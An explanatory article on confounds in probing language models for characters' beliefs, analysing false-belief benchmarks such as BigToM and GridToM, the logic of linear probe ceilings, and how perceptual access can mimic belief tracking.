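# Confounds in probing language models for belief states

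## False-belief stories and linear probes

Probing tests what information a neural network carries in its internal computations. A researcher runs many texts through the network, stores the numbers it computes, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of each text from those numbers alone. In 2024, two research groups used probes to study beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave language models short stories about a character who is either right or wrong about some fact, and reported that probes could predict, well above chance, whether a statement was true from the character's point of view. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended this work to twelve models. They argued that it matters in practice because a model may be wrong about what somebody believes without the mistake showing in its text.

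Linear probes trained on false-belief stories may detect something other than a character's belief. That belief correlates with simpler facts about the story, such as whether the character saw what happened or what is true at the end. A probe that detects one of these facts can score well even if the model doesn't represent belief.

### The story of Noor

Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether children understand that other people can be mistaken. In the best-known version, from a 1985 paper by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith, Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for the toy when she comes back, and the right answer is the basket. Sally has to be out of the room because if she saw Anne move the toy, a child could answer correctly by reporting where it is, without considering what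 Sally believes. The task tests what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and to others.

*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced BigToM, a large set of false-belief stories for testing language models. One of them will serve as the example throughout. A customer asks Noor, a barista, for a cappuccino with oat milk, and she fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy with something else, a coworker who did not hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. One version of the story then ends "Noor sees her coworker swapping the milk," so she correctly believes that the pitcher holds almond milk. In the other version she does not see the swap and wrongly believes that the pitcher still holds oat milk.

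Every BigToM story follows the same causal template, with slots for the setting, the character's desire, what she first perceives, what she believes as a result, an event that changes the world, and whether she perceives that event. GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each slot, and Gandhi and colleagues combined the sentences in different ways. They drew 25 conditions from each of 200 filled templates, for 5,000 test items. Some conditions state the character's initial belief, and others leave it to be inferred. The task is to infer what she believes, to predict what she will do next or, in the hardest conditions, to infer her belief from her action. The two probing groups concentrated on the simplest condition, "forward belief", where the task is to infer her belief from what she perceived.

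BigToM also has a control condition in which nothing relevant changes. For example, a musician starts to play while Noor makes her coffee, and the oat milk stays where it is.

Gandhi and colleagues added a scoring rule that addresses, for model answers, much of the trouble that later arose with probes. They credited a model with a false-belief item only if it also got the true-belief version of the same story right. A model that fails to register the swap will answer "oat milk" in both versions, which happens to be correct in the false-belief version. The rule can make a large difference. In the results that Zhu and colleagues list, text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, answered 82% of false-belief items correctly but only 65% of story pairs. GPT-4's score barely changed, from 98% to 97%.

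### Activations, layers and heads

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into three tokens (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Changing one word of Noor's story changes the activations but not the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

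A transformer keeps one running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update and adds it to this vector. Part of the update comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. The rest comes from attention heads, the only components that move information from one token to another. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and builds a weighted mixture of their vectors. These weights let a head connect the word "milk" at the end of a text with the words "does not see" a dozen tokens earlier.

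Writing *r* for the residual stream, the attention part of the update at layer *l* is

$$r_{l+1} = r_l + \sum_{h} Q_l^h \,\mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h r_l)$$

Here *P* compresses the stream into a smaller space that belongs to head *h*, Att mixes information across tokens, and *Q* maps the result back to full width so that the model can add it to the stream. The models that Bortoletto and colleagues studied range in size from Pythia-70M, which has six layers and a stream 512 numbers wide, to Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers with 64 heads each and a stream 8,192 numbers wide.

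A researcher must therefore decide which activations to probe. Zhu and colleagues chose the output of individual attention heads, before *Q* maps it back, and trained a separate probe for every head in Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat. Bortoletto and colleagues trained one probe per layer on the residual stream, because it combines the contributions of the heads and the feed-forward networks and feeds directly into the model's output. Both groups took the activation at the last token. In these models, a token's activation can depend only on that token and those before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text.

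### How to train a probe

Zhu and colleagues give the model a story followed by a statement, with no question or instruction. For Noor, the statement is either "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" or "The milk pitcher contains oat milk," neither of which mentions her. If a probe can decode her point of view at the final token, the model has computed something about it without being prompted to.

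The researcher stores the last-token activation, a vector *v*, together with a label *y* that is 1 if the statement counts as true and 0 if it counts as false. After repeating this for many stories, the researcher fits a logistic regression:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot v + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-t)}$$

The probe multiplies each number in *v* by a weight from *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and squashes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* so as to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the *N* training items,

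$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ y_i \log \hat{y}_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - \hat{y}_i) \right]$$

which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The language model itself does not change.

The weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures only how far *v* lies along it. It predicts "true" on one side of a flat boundary and "false" on the other. The probe is linear because it can only weight and add the numbers it gets, not combine them by any more complicated rule. Many researchers prefer linear probes because of this restriction. As Millière explains, a more powerful classifier might work out the label itself from other information in the activations, in which case we would learn little about the language model from its success.

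Even a linear probe can overfit. With the initial belief left unstated, BigToM's forward-belief stories yield at most 800 texts (200 templates, each with two endings and two statements), while a probe on the residual stream of Llama-2-70B has 8,192 weights. With so many more weights than examples, the probe can usually fit any set of training labels perfectly, so its accuracy on the training items is uninformative. It has to be tested on held-out items, which it did not see in training. Guessing between two equally frequent labels gets 50%. Bortoletto and colleagues found that their probes on the earliest layers scored below 50% on held-out items, which they attributed to overfitting. Held-out testing detects a probe that has memorised its examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut that works just as well on the held-out stories. Later sections cover further controls, including selectivity,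 a comparison with arbitrary labels.

### Two labels, three variables

"Counts as true" can be defined in two ways. The protagonist label records whether the statement is true according to the character's belief, and the oracle label records whether it is true in the story's world. Both labels refer to the end of the story, which matters because Noor's pitcher contained oat milk at the start of every version.

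These labels depend on three binary variables. The variable *e* is 1 if the change happened, and *a* is 1 if the character saw it. The variable *s* is 1 if the statement names the new state, here almond milk, and 0 if it names the old one. The table gives every combination for Noor, including the control story with the musician, where there is no change for her to see.

| How the story goes | Statement | *e* | *a* | *s* | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
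|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, Noor sees it | almond milk | 1 | 1 | 1 | true | true |
| Swap, Noor sees it | oat milk | 1 | 1 | 0 | false | false |
| Swap, Noor does not see it | almond milk | 1 | 0 | 1 | false | true |
| Swap, Noor does not see it | oat milk | 1 | 0 | 0 | true | false |
| No swap, a musician plays | almond milk | 0 | – | 1 | false | false |
| No swap, a musician plays | oat milk | 0 | – | 0 | true | true |

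The two labels differ only in the third and fourth rows, where Noor misses the swap. The two probing groups trained on the first four rows, so *e* is always 1 in their data.

The variable *a* concerns what Noor perceived. A reader must first work out what she perceived, then infer what she believes as a result. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) tests language models on these two steps separately and finds that they do well on the first but need help with the second. A model could therefore carry accurate information about *a* and still fail to infer what Noor believes.

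### Confounds, and three claims to keep apart

In this setting, a confound is a variable that predicts the label and that the probe could be detecting instead of belief. The variable can help the probe only if it is detectable in the activations and related to the label, alone or in combination with other variables.

If a researcher trained a protagonist probe only on false-belief stories, the protagonist label would be the opposite of the oracle label on every item. A probe could then score 100% on Noor's beliefs by detecting what is actually in the pitcher and reversing the answer, and testing it on held-out stories of the same kind could not reveal this. Adding true-belief stories removes this confound, but not necessarily others.

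Linguists faced the same problem with grammar. In simple sentences, the noun closest to the verb is often its subject, so a model can pick the right verb form by matching the last noun before it. This shortcut fails in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb agrees with "keys" but the closest noun is "cabinet". Millière describes how Tal Linzen and colleagues tested models on sentences with a misleading noun between the subject and the verb, because the rule and the shortcut give different answers only in those sentences.

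When a paper reports that a model "represents" a character's belief, it may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict the protagonist label on held-out items better than chance. Probe accuracy tests this directly, provided that the probe reads the label from the model's activations rather than computing it itself.

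A stronger claim is that the probe decodes information specifically about belief. High accuracy alone cannot establish this, because a confound can produce the same score. The researcher has to find or write stories in which belief and its correlates predict different probe outputs, then check which prediction the probe's output matches.

Even if a probe can decode information from a model's activations, the model may not use it to produce its answers. Millière cites work by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who removed particular grammatical information from a model's activations and measured how much its performance suffered. High decoding accuracy did not always go with a large effect. The same caution applies to belief stories. Zhu and colleagues found heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct that carry the protagonist label, but without intervention the model answered only 33% of false-belief questions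 correctly, against 95% of true-belief ones, so most of its false-belief answers did not reflect whatever those heads contain.

To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answers change. Even if they do, the information may not be about belief. Suppose a direction in activation space stood for "Noor did not see the swap". Pushing the activations along it might well change the model's answer about what she believes. The experiment would then show that the model uses the variable *a*, but not necessarily that it represents her belief.

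## What a belief label contains

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, ran their main experiment on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. For each of these 1,024 heads, they trained one probe on the oracle label and another on the protagonist label. They used both versions of BigToM's forward-belief stories, leaving out the stories on which they later tested the model's answers.

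Probes predicted the oracle label accurately from heads in all but the earliest layers, and most accurately from those in the middle layers. For the protagonist label, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a small group of middle-layer heads classified over 80% of the validation items correctly. Zhu and colleagues concluded that these heads encode what another agent believes. The oracle label was also easier to decode than the protagonist label in DeepSeek-7B-Chat.

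They also trained a four-way probe, which predicts both labels at once. It has four classes, one for each combination of the protagonist label and the oracle label. For each class *c*, the probe computes a separate weighted sum of the activation *v*, and a function called softmax turns the four sums into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot v + b_c)}{\sum_{k} \exp(w_k \cdot v + b_k)}$$

The probe predicts the class with the largest sum. Some heads did well at this too, and Zhu and colleagues inferred that these heads encode the two agents' beliefs jointly, including whether the agents agree.

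In an appendix, they repeated the training on 100 random splits of the data and averaged the results for the ten best heads.

| What the probe predicts | Guessing | Ten best heads, mean accuracy | Layers of those heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle label | 50% | 97.1–97.8% | 13–15 |
| Protagonist label | 50% | 76.5–78.3% | 10 |
| Both labels (four-way) | 25% | 77.9–79.0% | 12–16 |

These averages are more reliable than the 80% in the main text. When 1,024 heads are compared on a single split, a few will score unusually well by chance, and averaging removes most of that advantage.

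The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites the experiment as evidence that the model keeps the two perspectives apart. Whether the experiment supports that reading depends on what the labels contain. Zhu and colleagues do not break the labels down into simpler variables, but their published design makes this possible.

### The truth table

The change happens in every story in the study, so a statement is true in the story's world exactly when it names the new state. The oracle label therefore equals *s*.

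If Noor sees the swap (*a* = 1), she believes the pitcher holds almond milk, so the statement is true from her point of view when *s* = 1. If she misses the swap (*a* = 0), she still believes the pitcher holds oat milk, so the statement is true from her point of view when *s* = 0. The protagonist label is therefore true exactly when *s* equals *a*.

| Text | *a* | *s* | Protagonist label | Oracle label | Do the labels agree? |
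|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap; "almond milk" | 1 | 1 | true | true | yes |
| Noor sees the swap; "oat milk" | 1 | 0 | false | false | yes |
| Noor does not see it; "almond milk" | 0 | 1 | false | true | no |
| Noor does not see it; "oat milk" | 0 | 0 | true | false | no |

The protagonist label is true when both conditions hold or neither does. This rule is the negation of exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The difference doesn't matter for a probe, because reversing the sign of every weight turns a detector of one into a detector of the other.

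In the table, neither *a* nor *s* predicts the protagonist label by itself, which is a strength of the design. Half of the texts with "does not see" are labeled true and half false, and the same holds for the texts that end in "oat milk". A probe that has learned only to detect the negation, or only to tell which milk is named in the statement, will score 50%. So will a probe that detects what is actually in the pitcher, whether or not it reverses the answer.

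Each class of the four-way label, however, corresponds to exactly one combination of *a* and *s*. For example, "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle" applies exactly when Noor did not see the swap and the statement names the old milk. The last column, which records whether the protagonist and the oracle agree, matches *a* in every row. A head can therefore indicate whether they agree by indicating only whether Noor saw the swap, which the last sentence of the story states.

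### How a four-way probe can succeed without belief

Suppose that a head carries *a* and *s* in an additive code, meaning that each variable has its own direction in the activations and nothing represents their combination. Let *A* be +1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she did not, and let *S* be +1 if the statement names the new state and −1 if it names the old one. The activation is then

$$v = m + A\,p + S\,q$$

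where *m* is an average activation and *p* and *q* are two directions, which we can take to be at right angles. The four kinds of text sit at the corners of a rectangle.

A four-way linear probe can identify every corner. For the class with values $A_c$ and $S_c$, it can choose weights that give the score

$$A_c A + S_c S$$

The correct class then scores 2. The two classes that match the text on only one variable score 0, and the class that matches it on neither variable scores −2. The correct class always has the highest score, so the probe's accuracy is 100%.

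This head contains "Noor saw it" and "the statement names almond milk" as two separate facts, but nothing in it represents what Noor believes. The probe combines the two facts when it picks the largest of its four sums. The researcher then gives the combination with the largest sum a name that refers to beliefs.

The published figures are weak evidence that this happens, at least in part. The joint label determines the protagonist label. The best four-way head, in layer 12, gets the joint label right 79.0% of the time, so its four-way probe must get the protagonist label right at least that often. But the same head is not among the ten best for the protagonist label alone, so a two-way probe trained directly on that label averages at most 76.5% there. None of the other nine best four-way heads is on that list either. The minimum gaps are small, from 1.4 to 2.5 points, but they all go in the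 direction we would expect if the four-way probe were doing some of the combining itself.

The same caution applies to one of the paper's arguments for generality. Zhu and colleagues compared heads across BigToM and ToMi, an older benchmark of stories in which people enter and leave rooms while others move objects. Heads that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.86. But they used four-way probes, so the correlation may simply reflect the same heads carrying *a* and *s* in both kinds of story.

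### The 75% ceiling

A two-way probe for the protagonist label is a much harder test. It computes a single weighted sum and calls the statement true if the sum is positive. With an additive code, that sum has the form

$$f(A, S) = c + \alpha A + \beta S$$

Add up the scores of the two texts whose protagonist label is true, then those of the two texts whose label is false:

$$f(1,1) + f(-1,-1) = 2c = f(1,-1) + f(-1,1)$$

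To get all four texts right, the probe would need both scores on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative. But the two totals are equal, so the probe must get at least one text wrong. The rule $f = A + S - 1$, for example, gets three right. It classifies a statement as true only if Noor saw the swap and the statement names almond milk, so it is wrong only when she missed the swap and the statement names oat milk. The probe's accuracy on a balanced set of texts can therefore be at most 75%.

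This holds for each story separately, so the directions of *p* and *q* can differ between a story about milk and a story about mangoes. Random variation does not raise the ceiling either, as long as it has the same distribution in all four kinds of text.

Logistic regression will usually do worse than 75%. Training starts from weights of zero, where the probe gives every text a probability of one half. The slope of the loss at that point depends on the difference between the summed activations of the "true" texts and those of the "false" texts. In an additive code both sums are 2*m*, so the slope is zero. Since the loss of a logistic regression has no other minimum, training can't improve on these weights. In a real sample, a slight shortage of one kind of text can make the probe learn a rule that gets the other three right, while a slight surplus can make it learn a rule that gets only that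 one right. Over many splits these effects roughly cancel, and the average accuracy ends up near 50%.

A score above 75% therefore requires something more than an additive code. Written as numbers, the protagonist label is

$$y_p = 1 - a - s + 2as$$

The last term is the product of the two variables, which is 1 only when both are 1. If the activations contain a direction for this product, or for anything that varies with it, a linear probe can add it to the other two and predict the label perfectly.

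The best protagonist heads exceed the ceiling by 1.5 to 3.3 points. Zhu and colleagues tested them against a baseline of 75%, which equals the ceiling, but they give no reason for choosing it and also used it for the four-way probe. All ten heads beat this baseline, even after a correction for multiple tests. The margin is less secure than it looks, because the 100 splits reuse the same stories. The confidence interval for the best head, 77.4% to 79.2%, therefore shows how much its accuracy varies between splits, not how accurate it would be on new stories. The correction, as they describe it, also covers only these ten heads, although they were the best of 1,024.

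Still, an additive code is unlikely to explain these scores, because it would average about 50% over many splits. All ten heads are in the same layer, which would be a strange coincidence if they had been selected by chance. Their errors are also spread fairly evenly. A probe that gets three kinds of text right would score 100% on true-belief stories and 50% on false-belief stories, or the reverse. One of the layer-10 heads averaged 77.4% on true-belief and 77.5% on false-belief stories, and even the most lopsided of the ten scored 82.9% and 70.5%. A probe could even out its averages by favouring one condition on some splits and the other condition on the rest, but it would not average more than 75%. These heads probably carry some combination of *a* and *s*.

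We can conclude much less from the heads that scored 50% on the protagonist label. A head would get that score if it had no information about whether Noor saw the swap, but also if it carried *a* and *s* perfectly without combining them.

Using a more powerful probe does not help either. Zhu and colleagues also trained neural networks with one hidden layer of 256 units as probes, and accuracy rose overall. They took this to suggest that some heads represent beliefs in a more complex, nonlinear way. But a hidden layer can compute the product of *a* and *s* itself, so the ceiling no longer applies, and a high score may reflect what the probe computed from two separate facts.

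### Where a combined term can come from

Belief tracking should produce a combined term. A model that has inferred that Noor believes the milk is oat milk can compare this belief with the statement, and the result is the protagonist label. A probe that could not beat 75% would have been evidence against Zhu and colleagues' claim. But a network can also combine two variables without representing anyone's belief.

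The model might, for example, have a feature that is active only when Noor saw the swap (*a*) and the statement names almond milk (*s*). This feature is the product *as*. A probe can combine it with *a* and *s* to recover the protagonist label in all four cases, including the one in which the statement names oat milk and Noor wrongly believes it, even if the model doesn't represent her wrong belief.

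The product may even arise by accident. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a LessWrong post, tests Rohin Shah's suggestion that language models linearly represent the XOR of two features even where they have no obvious use for it. The texts were short true or false statements about the locations of cities. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". A model has no apparent reason to work out whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" is present. Yet a linear probe on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B could predict this almost perfectly, and the author, who had set out to refute Shah's suggestion, conceded that he was right.

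One explanation, proposed by a commenter on the post, fits attention heads particularly well. A head distributes a fixed amount of attention among the tokens. If it fetches information about two features, more weight on one leaves less for the other, so the first feature's effect on the activations depends slightly on whether the second is present. In Noor's story, a head that attends to both "does not see" and the milk would encode "does not see" slightly differently in the "oat milk" and "almond milk" texts. A linear probe can exploit even a small difference if it is systematic.

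Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, studied a toy network trained to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs. In the discussion of the LessWrong post, Newgas argued that a network that learns one such operation also makes the others linearly readable, because the same circuitry supports all of them, so XOR would be a by-product. Reading out XOR takes different probe weights from reading out the inputs, which may be why ordinary probes often generalise well despite these extra combinations.

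It is unclear how common such by-products are. Another commenter tried a similar experiment on a different model, combining "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes for each feature scored over 90%, but the probe for the XOR never exceeded 75%, the limit for an additive code. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, a different commenter found XOR scores above 75% only in the last layer and at a particular point in training. Some models may therefore not combine every pair of features, but finding a combination still doesn't prove that it serves a purpose.

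### Untrained networks as a baseline

To find out how much of a probe's score depends on what the model has learned, a researcher can run the same texts through a network with the same architecture but random weights, then train the same probe on its activations. This is an established check in probing research. A random network still passes on a good deal of information about its input, and *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports earlier findings that probes on randomly initialised models perform surprisingly well on properties of both single words and whole sentences.

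*Emergent World Representations* (2022) shows how to use the comparison. The researchers trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello, then trained probes to predict the state of each square from the network's activations. Probes with one hidden layer had error rates of 1.7% to 11.3%, depending on the network layer, when the network had learned from synthetic games. The same kind of probe had error rates of 25.4% to 26.4% on a network with random weights. Because the probe got almost three quarters of the squares right even on the untrained network, the evidence for a learned representation is the difference between the two error rates.

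Zhu and colleagues include no untrained network in their probing results or the additional statistics in their appendices. If the heads of a randomised Mistral also scored about 77% on the protagonist label, we could infer nothing from that score about what Mistral had learned. If they scored about 50%, we could conclude that the combined term in layer 10 comes from training.

The second outcome seems more likely from the LessWrong experiment, though the evidence is indirect. Its author shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B and retrained the probes. The new probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", since a given word has the same embedding wherever it occurs, but the probe for their XOR no longer exceeded 75% accuracy. However, a commenter who passed artificial inputs through small random networks found that an XOR did become linearly decodable, provided the input contained many copies of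 each feature. Language models may well store features redundantly, so the baseline must be measured with the same architecture and stories rather than inferred from a general rule about random networks.

It also matters which parts of the model are randomised. One option is to keep the trained word embeddings and randomise everything above them, as *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* did with ELMo, an older language model. Mistral randomised this way would still have learned vectors for "see", "not" and "milk", but none of the learned computation that combines them. This would separate what the words contribute from what the layers add.

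Scores from such baselines can also fall below 50%, as some did for the shuffled LLaMA. In the discussion of the post, its author and a commenter attributed this to how researchers split small datasets. If "India" happens to appear in more true than false statements in the training set, it must appear in more false than true ones in the held-out set, so a probe that has learned this pattern does worse than chance there. The same effect may have contributed to the low scores that Bortoletto and colleagues found in the earliest layers of their models.

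Even a clear difference between the trained and the untrained network would not show that the model uses what the probe finds. The trained LLaMA carried the XOR of "Alice" and "not" and the shuffled one did not, so the combination counts as learned by this test, but it has no evident function. Another commenter pointed out that a randomised model is a poor way to rule out incidental combinations, because training itself may produce rich, general-purpose activations from which a probe can read almost anything.

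A stricter comparison would therefore use the trained model as well. A researcher could put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each BigToM story and train a probe to predict whether exactly one of two things is true: the story begins with "Alice", and the statement names the new state. This label has the same logical form as the protagonist label, but nobody's belief depends on it. If the heads in layer 10 decoded it just as well, their scores on the protagonist label would not be evidence that they represent beliefs. If they decoded only the protagonist label, the evidence that they represent beliefs would be considerably stronger, because the model would be combining *s* with what Noor saw and not with just any feature that happens to be present.

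### Telling true-belief stories from false-belief stories

Another way to look for belief is to ignore the statements and train a probe to tell true-belief stories from false-belief ones. This test is easier to pass by a shortcut, though it may seem more direct because the label describes Noor's state of mind and not a sentence about milk. When the swap always happens, her belief is true if she saw it and false if she did not, so the label is *a* itself. The probe does not need to combine *a* with anything else, the 75% ceiling does not apply, and the probe could reach 100% by detecting the difference between "sees" and "does not see".

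*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) later applied the two-label design to multimodal models, which process images or video as well as text, by training a probe for each label on every attention head. In LLaVA-Next-Video, probes on many heads predicted the protagonist label accurately, and the paper presents the four clusters in the heads' activations as evidence that the heads separate the two perspectives. However, an additive code of *a* and *s* would also produce four clusters in any set of stories where the change always happens. The accuracy of the two-way protagonist probe is more informative, because an additive code cannot raise it above 75%.

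The label "true belief" differs from *a* only in stories where nothing changes. In the musician story from Gandhi and colleagues, for example, no swap happens, so Noor has a true belief without having seen one.

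## Whether the character saw the event

A model can correctly answer what Noor believes about the milk from what was in the pitcher before the swap, what is in it now, and whether she saw the change. It doesn't need to represent her belief, so perceptual access (whether she saw the change) is the main rival explanation for a successful belief probe. However, perceptual access is not obviously a confound, because people also use what others have seen to work out what they believe.

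### The access rule

In a standard false-belief story, the right answer follows from a rule with three steps:

1. Identify the state before the change and the state after it.
2. Establish whether the character witnessed the change.
3. If she did, answer with the new state. If she did not, answer with the old one.

With *a* for access, as before,

$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{new state} & \text{if } a = 1 \\ \text{old state} & \text{if } a = 0 \end{cases}$$

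The rule gives the right answers for both Noor and Sally. The musician story has only one state, so it doesn't matter which branch applies. The rule gets every forward-belief item in BigToM right because the template's perception slot determines the correct answer.

The rule also gives the protagonist label, since a statement is true for Noor exactly when it names the state that the rule selects. A model that followed the rule would have to combine *a* with the two states, and the result could appear in its activations. The access rule could therefore explain the scores of Mistral's layer-10 heads just as well as belief tracking could.

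The rule is much simpler than belief tracking, though. It covers only one event and one way of learning about it, so it ignores what somebody may have told Noor and what she may notice later. It also can't produce the answer that she has no idea what is in the pitcher. Standard stories don't include any of these complications.

### Absence markers

A reader has to infer whether a character had access to an event, but most stories contain words that make the inference trivial. Those words and the character's access can vary independently, as these possible endings for Noor's story show.

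| Ending | Contains "does not see"? | Did Noor see the swap? |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees her coworker swapping the milk. | no | yes |
| Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk. | yes | no |
| Noor is in the stockroom while her coworker swaps the milk. | no | no |
| Noor does not see the musician arrive, because she is watching her coworker swap the milk. | yes | yes |

The original story has only the first two endings, in which the marker and access coincide perfectly.

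A probe could exploit the marker "not" in the ending. If an attention head attends to it, the head's output at the last token gains a component that is present whenever Noor misses the swap and absent whenever she sees it. A probe can separate true-belief from false-belief stories by detecting this component alone. For the protagonist label, the negation must also be combined with the milk named in the statement, but combining "not" with "oat" need not involve belief, just as combining "Alice" with "not" did not in the LessWrong experiment.

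Other datasets have other markers. In ToMi, a sentence such as "Lucas exited the cellar" means that Lucas will miss what happens next, and characters are assumed to see everything that happens in the room they are in. Some versions of the Sally-Anne story include the statement that the character "doesn't know what happened" while he was away.

The last two endings in the table can distinguish a probe that detects access from one that detects the words "does not see", but not from one that detects belief, because Noor's belief still depends entirely on whether she saw the swap. Some researchers don't distinguish access from belief. For example, the CARD study, discussed in the next section, labels whether an agent saw an event as "belief".

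### An open or a closed door

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* introduced GridToM, a set of 1,296 captioned videos in which a door determines whether an agent can see an event. Each video shows a grid from above, with three rooms and two agents drawn as coloured triangles. In the paper's example, the white agent enters the red room while the yellow agent watches. The yellow agent then goes into the green room, and the white agent moves to the purple room. The test question is where the yellow agent believes the white agent is.

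The researchers built 648 scenarios and made two versions of each. In the true-belief version, the yellow agent leaves its door open, sees the move and believes that the white agent is in the purple room. In the false-belief version, it closes the door and still believes that the white agent is in the red room. Everything else stays the same, so the access rule gives the correct belief in both versions. The captions supply the second step of the rule by stating either that the yellow agent "can see everything happening outside the green room" or that it cannot see anything there.

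The paper shows its probes' accuracy only as colour maps, with 50% as the baseline and no exact numbers. In LLaVA-Next-Video, the attention heads with accurate probes are found from the middle layers to the last. The researchers set aside 148 samples for the probes and used a quarter of them for validation, so some of the best heads' accuracy may be due to chance.

The choice of training examples is a bigger problem. For true-belief stories, the probe had to distinguish correct from incorrect statements about the agent's belief. For false-belief stories, it had to distinguish positive examples, which contained the video as the yellow agent would see it, with everything beyond the closed door masked, from negative examples, which contained the full view from above. The paper calls this "perspective separation". But a probe can separate these examples by detecting that part of the picture is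 missing, which requires no information about what the agent saw or believes. The 75% ceiling for an additive code doesn't apply here either, because a single property of the input determines the label. High accuracy on this contrast is therefore very weak evidence for belief.

Given both video and captions, GPT-4o answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones. Llama-3.3-70B, which received only the captions, scored 100% and 0%. Both models almost always named the first room, regardless of the door, even though the captions state what the agent could see. The researchers attribute this to an overreliance on patterns from false-belief tasks. Doubao-1.5-Pro-32k answered every question of both kinds correctly from the captions alone.

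LLaVA-Next-Video, the model with the promising probes, scored 53.2% on true-belief and 42.8% on false-belief questions, but got both versions right in only 0.8% of pairs. It must therefore have gotten exactly one version right in about 94% of pairs, as a model would if it named the same room both times. Any information its heads carry about the door had almost no effect on its answers. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions raised the share of pairs with two right answers to 22.0%, still below the 25% expected from independent guesses.

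### Measuring access and belief separately

If access and belief are different, a model might get one right and the other wrong. *Perceptions to Beliefs* tested this in 2024 on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3 70B. Chani Jung and colleagues took stories from ToMi and conversations from FANToM, a benchmark in which people join and leave a discussion. They recorded which characters perceived each sentence, then asked the models to do the same. On average, the models correctly identified the perceivers for 78.1% of the sentences in ToMi and 92.6% of the utterances in FANToM. Most models did about equally well on true-belief and false-belief stories.

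Next, the researchers gave the models the correct list of perceivers along with the story and asked the usual belief question. This left only the third step of the access rule, so the task should have been easy. Yet Claude 3 Sonnet correctly answered only 38.4% of ToMi's false-belief questions, compared with 97.0% of the true-belief ones. Llama-3 70B scored 32.0% and 81.0%, respectively.

In a final condition, Jung and colleagues deleted every sentence describing something the character had not perceived. Accuracy on the false-belief questions rose to at least 97% for all five models they tested this way. They concluded that the models struggle to suppress irrelevant information, which psychologists call a lack of inhibitory control. But the deletion also removes the object's move from the story, so the character's belief matches the object's last reported location, and a model can answer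 by reporting where the object is. The high scores show that these models could answer simple questions about location, and that their earlier errors came from using information the character lacked. They provide little evidence about whether the models can represent a belief that conflicts with the facts.

Models that were better at identifying perceivers were not reliably better at answering questions about belief, which also suggests that the two abilities are distinct. With only eight models, though, the analysis could miss even a moderate correlation.

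Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, ran a similar comparison on much newer models. In the household part of their study, two agents move objects around a house, look into rooms and send each other messages. The model reads the whole history. In one request, it lists every location that each agent has seen or been told of for each object, including outdated ones. In another, it states where each agent now believes the object to be, or that the agent doesn't know. In a third, it receives the correct list of locations and answers the belief question again. Each request is independent, so an error in one cannot affect the next.

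The table gives the percentage of correct entries. An outdated belief is one that was correct until the object moved without the agent's knowledge.

| Model | Access | Belief | Belief, access supplied | Outdated beliefs, access supplied | "Doesn't know", access supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.8 | 49.3 | 60.2 | 22.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.2 | 60.3 | 69.0 | 24.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.3 | 62.8 | 91.4 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
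| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.8 | 71.2 | 92.3 | 82.6 | 84.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.5 | 94.7 | 99.6 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Telling the models who had learned what helped all of them, and it helped Qwen3.5-27B and Claude Opus 5.5 most. Many of these two models' errors about belief must therefore have come from misjudging who had learned what. The two smallest models still got more than three quarters of the outdated beliefs wrong, so they also had trouble working out what a character believed from what the character had learned. Beliefs that should stay the same can also be harder for a model to get right than beliefs that should change. When Claude Opus 5.5 worked from the story alone, it made errors on 35.7% of the beliefs that should have stayed the same for lack of new evidence, but on only 7.6% of those that should have changed.

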